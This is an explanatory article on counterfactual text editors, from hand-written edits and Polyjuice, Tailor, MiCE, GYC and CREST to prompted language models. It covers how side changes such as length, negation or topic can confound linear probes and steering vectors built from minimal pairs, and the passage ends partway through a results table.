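# Automatic counterfactual editors and checking that an edit changed only the target property

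## Minimal pairs, counterfactual edits and what a probe learns from them

A counterfactual editor is a model or procedure designed to change one chosen property of a text, such as sentiment or formality, and leave everything else the same. Researchers use the resulting pairs of texts to study the internals of language models, often by training probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. The training pairs strongly affect whether a probe detects the intended property. For example, if an editor makes every formal version longer than the informal one, a probe trained on those pairs can rely partly on length to predict formality. Testing the probe on more pairs from the same editor will not reveal this problem.

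### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually pick one layer and take the list at the last token, because in a model of this type only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text. One can picture this list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a pair of texts as two points with an arrow between them.

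A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A score above some threshold counts as "property present". The weights form a direction in the activation space. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the simplest way to find this direction, which is to take the mean activation of the texts that have the property and subtract the mean of the texts that lack it. The threshold is halfway between the two classes' average scores. For paired texts, this gives the same direction as averaging the activation differences within each pair.

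Logistic regression is the common alternative. It adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two classes as well as possible, and it can end up with quite a different direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes between finding the plane that divides the two classes and finding the direction in which one text's activation would have to move to reach its partner's. The averaged arrow can also be added to a model's activations while the model writes, to push the output towards the property. It is then called a steering vector. Some of the evidence below comes from steering, since steering vectors are computed by the same subtraction.

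### Close pairs and loose pairs

Linguists use the term minimal pair for two words that differ in meaning and in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites Pike (1946) for this usage. For whole texts, the definition has to be slightly looser. Here, a minimal pair is two texts that differ in the target property and in as little else as possible. The target property is the one property the edit should change. Any other measurable attribute of the text, such as length, topic, tone or spelling, is an off-target attribute.

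*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives a pair that is close to ideal, "It is great for kids" and "It is not great for kids." Adding one word reverses the sentiment, while the subject, the people concerned and the register stay the same. But the negative version is also one word longer and contains a negation. This hardly matters in a single pair, but if a thousand pairs all worked by inserting "not", it would be hard to tell whether a probe had learned sentiment or negation, and the probe might well misclassify "It is not bad for kids."

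*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) pairs the formal prompt "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with the informal prompt "Text a friend about how the quarter went." The prompts differ in formality, but also in audience (a workplace or a friend) and medium (email or text message). Neither of these additional changes is entailed, meaning required by the new value of the target property, as a change of gender requires a change of pronoun. People also write formal messages to friends and informal emails at work. A probe trained on many pairs like this could therefore do well by detecting email instead of formality.

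Venkatesh and Kurapath were studying how many different vectors steer a model equally well, not trying to isolate formality. They averaged 50 pairs per trait into a steering vector, then added random directions at right angles to it. This barely changed the measured trait. With ten random directions per trait, the average effect size (the gap between the two sets of scores in units of their spread) was 0.119 in a Llama model and 0.131 in a Qwen model, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. A vector can evidently carry a lot of extra content and still steer, so successful steering does not prove that the pairs were clean. However, the extra content in this experiment was random, unlike a side change that recurs across pairs, so the results do not show that email-ness in a formality vector would be harmless.

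The email and the text message in the formality pair were written separately, so neither is a rewrite of the other. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, describe the aim of a counterfactual as imagining how a given text would look if one concept behind it were different. A counterfactual edit, in this sense, rewrites a text so that only the target property changes.

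### What a consistent side change does to the average

An off-target attribute becomes a confound when it goes with the target property across the pairs, so that a probe can use it instead. For a probe built from means, one can write down exactly how much damage this does, provided the effects of different attributes on the activations simply add up:

$$\bar d \;=\; \tau + \sum_k \bar\Delta_k\,\beta_k + \bar\varepsilon$$

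Here $\bar d$ is the mean activation difference over all pairs, and $\tau$ is the effect of the target property and anything it entails. For each off-target attribute $k$, $\bar\Delta_k$ is the attribute's average change within a pair, and $\beta_k$ is the effect of one unit of that attribute on the activations. The last term is leftover noise, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, the target property moves them by (1, 0), and each extra token of length moves them by (0, 0.05). If the versions with the property are on average 8 tokens longer, the mean difference is (1, 0) + 8 × (0, 0.05) = (1, 0.4), which points about 22 degrees away from the property's true direction.

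Twenty-two degrees is enough to matter when the probe scores new texts. With weights (1, 0.4), the score rises by 1 when a text gains the target property and by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 with each extra token. Fifty extra tokens therefore raise it as much as the property does, so the probe's score can't distinguish a text that is a few sentences longer from one that has the property.

If half of the edits instead add 8 tokens and the other half remove 8, each pair's difference vector is as far off the target axis as before, but the average length change is zero and the mean difference is (1, 0) again. Side changes in individual pairs are tolerable as long as they cancel on average. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) relies on the same cancellation. It notes that two items rarely differ along only one axis, and it averages over several baselines that share the intended axis so that the others cancel.

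Collecting more pairs averages out random differences but not systematic ones. If length changes vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, 50 pairs will typically leave an average difference of nearly 3 tokens by chance, which produces a tilt of about 8 degrees. With 5,000 pairs, the tilt falls below one degree. If the edits consistently add 8 tokens, the tilt is 22 degrees with either number of pairs.

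Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, show a case in which the tilt is visible in the generated images. They steer image generators by shifting the output of the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator. The direction of the shift comes from prompt pairs written by a language model. When the pairs for age took the form "young woman" and "old man", gender changed consistently with age, so averaging could not remove it. Pictures steered towards greater age also changed in apparent gender. Ekin and Gandelsman then asked for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and averaged only the activations of the words that carry the concept ("young" and "old"). The edits were cleaner, but the evidence is a set of example images, and because both changes were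 made together, it is hard to tell which one was responsible.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests how topic imbalance affects a steering vector. It uses ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and builds two datasets of equal size for them, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. A steering vector built from means, with the grand mean subtracted, scored 0.565 on the natural mix and 0.306 on the skewed data, a fall of 46%. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing the topic component, using true topic labels, raised the score to 0.583, so topic contamination very probably caused the fall.

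Edited pairs guard against this failure. If both halves of every pair are about cookery, the subtraction removes cookery, however lopsided the collection is as a whole. This works only to the extent that the editor leaves the topic alone. It also works less well where effects do not simply add up. For instance, if the model represents formality differently in recipes than in contracts, the average over cookery pairs gives the formality of recipes.

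### Trained classifiers can do worse

A classifier fitted to the same pairs can also exploit a consistent shift, and it may rely on the shift far more than the mean difference does. In the simplest textbook case, where both classes are normally distributed with the same spread and the coordinates vary independently, the best separating direction is the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its within-class variance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies a correction of this type when it measures accuracy.

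In the toy example, suppose the target coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class and length has a standard deviation of only 4 tokens, or 0.2 on the length coordinate, for a variance of 0.04. The direction (1, 0.4) then becomes (1, 10), about 84 degrees from the target axis, and the probe is effectively a length detector. This is the correct solution to the classification problem, because length separates these two classes better than the target property does. If the standard deviation is 40 tokens instead, the variance is 4 and the direction becomes (1, 0.1), which is closer to the target axis than the plain mean difference is. A small, consistent shift in length can therefore distort the probe more than a large, variable one.

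*Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear classifier probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't causally necessary for it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes probes that reach nearly 100% accuracy using only the prompt's format.

### Human editors, and what they cost

People wrote the first large collections of counterfactual edits by hand. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one revision, the "worst" scene in a sports film became the "wildest", and three stars out of ten became eight.

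Testing on the edited reviews showed how much ordinary classifiers relied on incidental features. A linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but only 51.0% of revised ones, which is about chance. Training on both originals and revisions raised accuracy to 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on revised ones. Training on twice as many originals instead gave only 54.3% on revised reviews, so the gain came from the edits rather than the extra data. The classifier had used words like "romantic" and "horror" as cues to sentiment. The editors mostly left such words in place, so when the training set included both versions of each review, the words no longer predicted sentiment.

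Human edits are not perfectly minimal, however. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared the positions they changed. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest, so there is seldom one obvious smallest edit. The revised reviews were also detectable. BERT, an earlier language model, distinguished them from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Because half of the originals were positive and half negative, signs of revision appeared under both labels. If every original had been positive, every negative review would have been a revised one, and signs of revision would have been confounded with the negative label.

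Gardner and colleagues wanted experts to write the edits, preferably the people who had built the dataset. Each of their contrast sets is a small group of texts similar to one original, usually with a different correct label, and is used for testing rather than training. On film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test texts to 84.2% on the contrast set, while human accuracy went from 94.3% to 93.9%. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label. This advice was reasonable in 2020, because a program that could write such edits would in most cases already have to be able to do the task.

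*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is the collection closest to what a probe needs. It contains restaurant reviews in which crowd workers changed one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). One example edit changes the lobster in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" from excellent to terrible and leaves the decor and the waiter as they were. This editing expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, and five workers labelled every text for each aspect. The majority label matched the edit's intended label in 99% of the edits.

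Edits that met their goal did not always stay close to the original review. Abraham and colleagues measured edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the longer text. The distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, and an edit at 0.77 has replaced most of the review. There were also small slips, as in a pair about a jazz brunch where the remark on service moves from the middle of the review to the end and "quiet" becomes "quite". *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) later used these reviews to study how language models internally represent the four aspects.

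Writing edits by hand took time and money. In pilot studies, Kaushik and colleagues' workers spent about 5 minutes revising a review and 4 revising a single sentence. They earned 65 US cents per revision, and the whole study cost $10,778.14. CEBaB's workers earned 25 cents per edit. Gardner and colleagues' experts needed 1 to 3 minutes per example for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, and 15 minutes per example for grammatical parsing. Each probe in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses 5,000 texts per class, so writing 5,000 edited partners by hand at 5 minutes each would take about 417 hours for one property.

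Manual editing is expensive, and Wu and colleagues point out that human editors also miss whole types of edit. An editor may turn "great" into "not great" but never think to turn "kids" into "no one". Wu and colleagues trained a model to propose the edits. Gat and colleagues, who call manual editing "accurate but expensive", prompted a large language model to change one concept and hold the confounding ones fixed.

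## Editors trained to perturb text

Before large language models could rewrite a text on request, researchers built systems to do it with smaller language models. Two of these, Polyjuice and Tailor, let the user choose the kind of change, such as a negation or a different tense. Three others, MiCE, GYC and CREST, search for an edit that changes the label a classifier assigns. All five date from 2020 to 2023.

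Parts of the older systems remain useful, although anyone building a probe today can prompt a much stronger model. Several of them blank out a few words and fill the gaps, so every other word stays the same, which a free rewrite doesn't guarantee. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) kept this mask-and-fill design in *CREST* and still ran Polyjuice and MiCE for comparison. The measures from these papers, such as the share of edits that flip a label and the edit distance per word, also apply to edits from any other source.

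### Polyjuice

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice by fine-tuning GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on pairs of similar sentences. GPT-2 can only continue a text from left to right, so they had to frame editing as continuation. Each training example is a single string that starts with the original sentence, a marker for the edit, and a control code, which is a word that names the type of change. The sentence then appears again with one or more blanks, followed by the words that fill them, in order.

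There are eight control codes. The examples all start from "A dog is embraced by the woman."

| Code | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| negation | a negation appears or disappears | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | a number or quantity | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | phrases move or trade places | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical | one word or noun phrase, with the same part of speech | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
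| resemantic | a short phrase, with the rest of the structure intact | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | a short phrase is added | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | a short phrase is removed | A dog is embraced. |
| restructure | the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

Wu and colleagues give the example of editing "It is great for kids" with the negation code. The version with blanks is "It is ___ great for ___", and Polyjuice fills them with "not" and "children" to produce "It is not great for children." The user can supply as much of the string as they like. Given only the original sentence, Polyjuice chooses the code, where to put the blanks and the words to fill them. If the user also supplies the code and the blanks, Polyjuice generates only the words.

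Negating the sentence did not require replacing "kids" with "children", and Polyjuice could do so only because there was a blank at that point. With a single blank, as in "It is ___ great for kids", the rest of the sentence cannot change, and the negation control code steers Polyjuice towards "not". Comparison models without control codes filled the same blank with "also" or "fun and".

Wu and colleagues built the training data from 186,451 sentence pairs. They combined six existing collections, including the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had revised (split into sentences), Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, and large sets of paraphrases. They also added pairs of near-identical sentences found in ordinary datasets, such as similar search queries. They made several training strings from each pair by blanking out just the changed words, the surrounding phrase or the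 whole sentence, which gave 657,144 strings in total.

A program assigned the control codes by comparing the parts of speech and grammar of the two sentences. When a pair contained several changes, the program chose the code for the change that most altered the meaning of its phrase. The pair "It is great for kids" and "It is not great for children" counts as a negation, because adding "not" alters the meaning more than replacing "kids" with a synonym. Some of Polyjuice's training examples therefore contained changes that their codes did not name. The training data also had 44,750 examples of lexical changes but only 9,549 of negation and 3,462 of quantifier changes.

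### How well Polyjuice performs

On 300 test sentences, Polyjuice's edits had an average Levenshtein distance of 0.25 from the originals. This distance is the number of word-level edits divided by the sentence length, so about a quarter of the words changed. Plain GPT-2 scored 0.70, but it was given only the first two words of each sentence and could hardly have stayed close. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that replaced individual words, stayed closer to the originals than Polyjuice, at 0.14, but its edits resembled one another more. T5, a Google model that can fill longer gaps, was not given the words it was replacing. It changed "for kids" to "idea" or "to meet you", where Polyjuice wrote "for any audience".

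To test the codes, Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with a copy trained without them. They ran 300 prompts for each code and counted a success if at least one of the three best outputs contained the right type of change. The negation code raised the success rate from 5% to 47%, the quantifier code raised it only from 50% to 56%, and the average gain was 26 percentage points. More than half of the negation prompts still failed under this lenient criterion, although some could not have succeeded. In "a dog is embraced by a ___", for instance, the blank is in the wrong place for a negation.

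Crowd workers judged that 78% of the edits to film-review sentences, 76% of those to questions and 86% of those to sentences from an inference dataset were likely to have been written by a native speaker. Wu and colleagues also describe an automatic filter for outputs to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original.

All of these tests used single sentences. Treviso and colleagues ran Polyjuice on whole film reviews that averaged 184 tokens, and its outputs averaged 95. Polyjuice was trained on strings of at most 120 tokens, including both the original and the edit, which probably explains the shorter outputs. Negative reviews made from positive ones in this way would be about half as long, so length would be severely confounded with sentiment.

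### Tailor

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave the user finer control than Polyjuice. A Polyjuice code names one type of change, whereas Tailor's codes describe every phrase the new sentence should contain. They do this with semantic roles, which record who acts (the agent), who is acted upon (the patient), and where, when or why. In "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient and the operating room is the location.

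Tailor's input begins with a header that lists these roles. For each phrase, the header gives all of the wording, part of it or none. For the verb, it gives the base form, the tense and whether the sentence is active or passive. The sentence follows, with blanks where new text may go, and a fine-tuned T5 model fills the blanks. When a sentence is to be edited, a separate program first identifies its roles, and the user then changes the header. Changing "past" to "present" produces "the doctor comforts the athlete", and swapping the wording of agent and patient produces "the athlete comforted the doctor".

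A model trained in the ordinary way tends to ignore such a header, because the surrounding words are often enough to predict the output. For example, in an operating room a doctor is more likely to comfort an athlete than the other way round, so the model can predict who comforts whom without using the header's label for the agent. Ross and colleagues countered this with unlikelihood training, for which they took correct examples and scrambled the header so that it no longer matched most of the sentence. Training makes the output more probable when the header is correct and less probable when it is scrambled, so the model can only do well if it uses the header. The final data had 223,000 correct examples and 541,000 scrambled ones.

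Unlikelihood training on the scrambled examples improved every measure. Tailor produced the right tense in 80.3% of cases, against 70.2% without this training, the right role in 70.5% against 60.3%, and the requested wording in 64.5% against 45.1%. Ross and colleagues tested Tailor on random changes to the headers of 1,000 sentences. Some of these headers were impossible to satisfy, so sensible requests should succeed more often. But Tailor sometimes generates garbled text, probably because of the training. Ross and colleagues suspect that it learned to avoid the scrambled examples by producing words that hardly ever occur in natural writing.

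The evaluation of Tailor also compared the phrases that changed with the phrases that should have changed. Weighted by length, only 66.5% of the changed material was in phrases where a change was intended. The rest was unintended, such as a rewritten location in a sentence where only the verb should have changed. Masking fewer phrases reduces the problem. The combined score for changing the right phrases and leaving the others alone was 67.4% when Tailor masked only the phrase to be edited. It fell by about 3% with two more phrases masked and by about 6% with six extra blanks.

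### MiCE

Neither Polyjuice nor Tailor takes a sentiment or a topic as its instruction. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, started from the label instead. They wanted to explain a classifier's decision by finding a small edit that would reverse it. If the classifier $f$ assigns the label $y_p$ to a text $x$, MiCE looks for an edit $e$ such that

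$$f(e(x)) = y_c, \qquad y_c \neq y_p,$$

where $y_c$ is the label the user wants to see instead. The true label of the edited text does not appear in this condition.

MiCE first trains an editor. For each token of a training text, it computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's score for the label would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent the token. It then masks the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients. The label is written in front of the masked text, and a T5 model learns to restore the missing words, so it learns which words go with the labels "positive" and "negative" in a given context.

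To edit a new text, MiCE again masks the tokens with the largest gradients, but puts the opposite label in front. Masking too few tokens may leave the classifier's decision unchanged, while masking too many makes the edit needlessly large, so MiCE runs a binary search for the share to mask. It tries four shares between 0% and 55%, with 15 fillings for each, and the classifier scores all the results. If none of them has the new label, the three best become the starting points for another round, with a maximum of three rounds.

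The sentence "It is great for kids", which is not from the MiCE paper, can illustrate the method's steps. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels it positive and has its largest gradient at "great". The search starts by masking 27.5% of the sentence, about one word out of five, so T5 receives the label "negative" and "It is ___ for kids." One of T5's fillings is "terrible", which changes the classifier's output to "negative". A smaller share would leave nothing to mask, so the final edit is "It is terrible for kids." Unlike Polyjuice's result, this edit contains no negation and has the same number of words as the original.

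Suppose the classifier learned from reviews in which "kids" mostly appeared in praise of family films and "teenagers" in complaints about cheap horror. The largest gradient could then be at "kids", and editing the sentence to "It is great for teenagers" could be enough to change the prediction. MiCE would return this edit because the prediction changed, even though a human reader would still call the sentence positive.

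On 5,000 film reviews, every MiCE edit flipped the classifier's label, and the edits changed 17.3% of the words on average. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor by masking random words instead of those with large gradients, the edits changed 25.7% of the words. When they skipped the editor's training, the edits changed 36.0% of the words, but 99.5% of them still flipped the label. A high flip rate against the classifier that guides the search is therefore weak evidence of a good editor, because the search tries candidates until one flips the label.

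The search is also slow. It took about 15 seconds per review on the hardware of the time, so 5,000 edits would take about 21 hours, which is still far faster than editing by hand. Despite its name, the method does not guarantee a minimal edit. Ross and colleagues point out that part of an edit might have been enough to flip the label.

### GYC and CREST

Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, or GYC for short, did without a trained editor. They used GPT-2 as it was and changed its internal state while it wrote. For every token it has processed, GPT-2 stores a set of numbers at each layer, and it uses them to predict the next word. GYC adds an adjustable offset to these stored numbers and tunes it to make the following sum as large as possible:

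$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda_H \mathcal{L}_H$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_p$, is the log-probability that GPT-2 reproduces the original text. The second, $\mathcal{L}_r$, measures how well the output meets the desired condition, for example by the positivity score a sentiment classifier gives it. The third rewards variety. At first only the first term's weight, $\lambda_p$, is above zero, which pushes GPT-2 to copy the input. Then $\lambda_p$ falls and the other weights rise, so the text moves away from the original towards the new label.

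For sentiment, GYC uses a differentiable score. The classifier takes GPT-2's scores for all possible next words as input instead of a finished sentence, so GYC can use calculus to find which direction to shift the offset. When a classifier accepts only finished text, GYC uses REINFORCE, which samples several outputs and makes the ones that score well more probable.

In one printed example, GYC rewrites "1st time burnt pizza was horrible." as "1st time burnt pizza is delicious", "1st time burnt coffee was delicious" and "1st time burned pizza was delicious." All three reverse the sentiment, but the first also changes the tense, the second the food and the third a spelling. Side changes will largely cancel in the average if they are this varied across a whole dataset, which three sentences can't establish.

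Madaan and colleagues used a separate classifier to label the edits. On restaurant and business reviews of at most 15 words, 70.3% of GYC's edits received a different label from the original, compared with 4.0% for a tool that mainly replaced single words. GYC's edits were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.61 against 0.85. On news topics, only 42.8% of GYC's edits received a different label. In one example, GYC was supposed to move "The country is at war with terrorism" from world news to a topic the paper calls sci-fi. It produced "The country is at war with piracy offenses" and two similar sentences, none of which is about science or science fiction.

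CREST goes back to masking and filling but chooses the words differently. Its masker is a classifier with two parts, trained together. One part selects a limited share of the words, called a rationale, and the other predicts the label from those words alone. The prediction therefore depends only on the selected words, whereas a gradient only estimates each word's importance. CREST blanks out the rationale, writes the opposite label in front and has a small T5 model fill the gaps. It does no search, and the user sets the share of words to mask in advance.

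Treviso and colleagues compared the editors on film reviews and used a separate RoBERTa classifier to check the labels. They changed parts of MiCE, including its guiding classifier, and ran it both with its binary search and with a fixed share of masked words. The original reviews averaged 184.4 tokens.

| Editor | New label according to the separate classifier | Edit distance | Average length in tokens |
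|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 0.14 | 183.7 |
| Polyjuice | 36.7% | 0.45 | 94.6 |
| MiCE, binary search | 72.1% | 0.20 | 171.3 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2% | 0.65 | 115.7 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8% | 0.33 | 180.9 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2% | 0.66 | 193.9 |

Polyjuice's low score is partly unfair because it was given no target label. When MiCE and CREST made larger edits, the separate classifier assigned the intended label more often. But human editors matched CREST's best score while changing far less of the reviews. Small edits can evidently reverse a review's sentiment, but the automatic editors mostly failed to find them. In a small study with two raters per dataset, the human edits were also rated highest for having the intended label and sounding natural, followed by CREST's and then MiCE's.

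### Controlling the form or searching for a flip

For probe data, these editors differ most importantly in what they hold fixed. A control code fixes the linguistic form of a change but not its effect on the target property. For example, "It is great for kids" stays positive if a lexical edit replaces "kids" with "adults", but turns negative if a negation edit replaces "kids" with "no one". When Wu and colleagues had people relabel Polyjuice's edits, 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, kept the original label.

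A probe trained on negation edits can learn the negation instead of the sentiment, even if only the edits that changed the label are kept. Reversing half of the edits, so that a negative sentence such as "It is not great for kids" loses its "not", does not help, because the negative sentence in every pair still contains "not". The simplest remedy is to mix types of edit. If only a quarter of the pairs use negation and the rest replace an adjective, the average difference in negation is a quarter of what it would be if every pair used negation.

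Different forms of the same change can also affect a model differently. Wu and colleagues applied the negation code to an inference task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "not" or "n't" changed about 43% of the classifier's neutral predictions to "contradiction". Replacing the article with "no", as in "No woman is looking out the window", changed 92.8% of them. A probe trained on only one of these forms might well fail on the others.

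Polyjuice's control codes do not hold off-target attributes steady. Wu and colleagues noticed that the editor was slightly more likely to produce negative words than positive ones in some contexts. If someone trains a probe for grammatical number on quantifier edits that always start from a singular sentence, the plural sentences could be slightly more negative on average.

Controlling the form is the right approach, however, when the target property is itself a matter of form, such as tense, voice, number or negation. To study how a model represents the passive, a researcher can use Tailor to turn "the doctor comforted the athlete" into "the athlete was comforted by the doctor". The passive requires the extra "was" and "by", so they are not an editing error, although the probe may still rely on them. The researcher then only needs to check that Tailor made the requested change and left the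 other phrases alone.

A classifier-guided search has the opposite weakness. It produces the target label, at least according to the guiding classifier, but accepts any change that does so. Ross and colleagues found an example in MiCE's edits of a film review that praised the cast's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with the rating 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 but left the praise alone, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. A sentiment probe trained on this pair would learn the difference between the two ratings.

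To see how common this was, Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 edits, out of 5,000, that changed at most 5% of the words. They listed the words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than their normal frequency would predict. When the goal was a negative label, the three most over-represented removals were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The insertions included "awful" and "disappointed", but also "1" and "4". The edits mixed sentiment words with ratings, so a probe trained on them would probably respond partly to each.

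They also planted a confound by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the correct answer in 10% of a reading-comprehension classifier's training examples. The classifier's test accuracy was 84%, the same as that of a classifier trained on clean data, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits for this classifier contained the phrase. MiCE had inserted it because doing so helped to change the classifier's answer.

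Ross and colleagues considered this a success because they had designed MiCE to expose such faults in classifiers. But if someone needs clean pairs to train a probe, a confound in the guiding classifier can pass into the probe's training data. The preference for small edits may make this worse. If changing one number flips the label, and a rewrite that changes the target property would take a dozen words, the search will favour changing the number. Ross and colleagues warn that naive training on MiCE's edits could reinforce the biases that the edits are meant to reveal.

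Checking the edits with a second classifier catches some of these cases. Treviso and colleagues discarded all CREST edits that had not changed the label according to CREST's own classifier. With 30% of the words masked, the separate RoBERTa classifier rejected 13.6% of the remaining film review edits, compared with 3.6% of the remaining edits on an inference task. The true number of bad review edits could be higher, because both classifiers were trained on the same collection of film reviews. If ratings out of ten caused errors in one classifier, they may well have caused the same errors in the other.

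## Rewriting by prompting a language model

Anyone with access to a large language model can describe an edit in ordinary words and get a rewritten text back, without training an editor first. This gives less control than the mask-and-fill editors do, because the model writes the whole text out again and only the prompt keeps the other words in place.

### What goes into the prompt

A full rewriting prompt has five parts: the source text, the current and desired values of the target property, a definition of that property, a statement of what must stay fixed, and an output format. Published prompts often define the property too briefly. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) prints the prompt for iFlip, an editor released in January 2026. The prompt contains the text, the label a classifier gave it, the desired label, an instruction to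 flip the label "with minimal changes", and a short hint about the task. The model must put its answer between two tags. The only definition of the target property is the hint and the label itself, a word such as "positive".

Asking the model to put its rewrite inside tags lets a program extract only the rewritten text. Language models often introduce a rewrite with a remark such as "Here is the revised version". If the remark stays in the edited half of every pair, a probe can use it to tell the halves apart.

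A vague definition does more damage, as an invented example shows. Suppose the source text is "Sam, can you get me the Q3 numbers by Friday? The boss wants them." A model asked only to make this formal might well write "Dear Sam, I hope you are well. Could you please provide the third-quarter figures by Friday? Our director has requested them. Many thanks." This version is more polite, adds a greeting and a sign-off, and has 23 words instead of 14. Suppose instead that the prompt defines formality as choosing formal words over colloquial ones, and requires politeness, greetings and the number of sentences to stay the same. A reasonable result is "Sam, can you send me the Q3 figures by Friday? The director requires them", which again has 14 words.

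Neither rewrite is wrong, because many people would count courtesy as part of formality. But a probe trained on pairs of the first kind could learn to detect greetings, and the editor wouldn't be at fault if the prompt didn't specify whether courtesy counts. Whether a change is off-target depends on the definition of the target property.

Published rewrites show the same effect on a single sentence. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They list six ways an answer can look better without being better, and apply each to "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Under "polished prestige style", it becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Under "assertive decisiveness", only one word changes, from "can" to "should". "Verbosity padding" keeps the sentence and adds an 18-word repetition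 of it. A request to make the answer "more professional" could produce any of these edits, or mix edits that have opposite effects on confidence, since "may anticipate" is arguably less confident than "can expect", while "should expect" is more so.

The list of what must stay fixed can be as specific as the definition. The prompt that He and colleagues use to add a behaviour to an answer forbids fixing mistakes, adding facts and rewriting unrelated sentences, and it allows the model to return nothing if no small edit will work. In one example, the editor made an answer about flying cattle more direct by putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and it kept the original's claim that cattle have wings. In another, it corrected "FM system" to "FM systems" while adding a mention of the source, so the editor doesn't always follow even an explicit ban on corrections.

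### Showing the editor what to change

Several procedures give the model something more concrete than a definition, such as a passage to borrow from or a list of words to work on.

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) uses retrieved text to guide GPT-3's edits. Its search model, trained on pairs of originals and counterfactuals, takes a text and finds passages in an unlabelled collection that resemble it but point to a different label. CORE puts excerpts from these passages into a prompt with a few worked examples, and GPT-3 then edits the original. In an invented example, a search for passages related to "It is great for kids" might return a complaint about children who were bored after ten minutes, and GPT-3 might then write "It is boring for kids".

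CORE uses retrieved passages to make its edits more varied. A model that reverses sentiment without them may repeat the same few substitutions, whereas the passages supply wording that people actually used. Classifiers trained with CORE's edits performed better on texts from unfamiliar sources than classifiers trained with other kinds of added data. Varied wording is also useful for a probe because side changes are then more likely to cancel out. However, retrieval could introduce a consistent side change. If most of the complaints in the collection were about horror films, for example, the negative versions would tend to mention horror.

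FIZLE needs neither a search model nor worked examples. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of it. In the naive version, the language model is prompted for a minimal edit that changes the label. In the guided version, the model first names the words that led to the label, then uses them to guide its edit. It picks these words by reading the text, whereas MiCE picks them using a classifier's gradients. A classifier's quirks therefore have less influence on where the text is edited, but the chosen words may not be the ones the classifier relied on.

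RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues (September 2026), bases each edit on exact phrases from the answers. It starts with a pair of answers to the same question, one of which a reward model scores higher, and a behaviour that might explain the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A language model decides whether the behaviour is present, absent or unclear in each answer, and copies out up to five phrases, of at most five words each, that show it. The method drops the behaviour unless it is clearly present in the higher-scored answer and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one. The editor then adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer or removes it from the higher-scored one, working outwards from the copied phrases.

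In a test of the procedure, GPT-5-mini (2025) made edits for 50 pairs of answers, once with a direct request and once with the full procedure. Two models then rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the requested change and left the rest alone.

| Kind of edit | Rated by | Direct request | With evidence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 9.60 |
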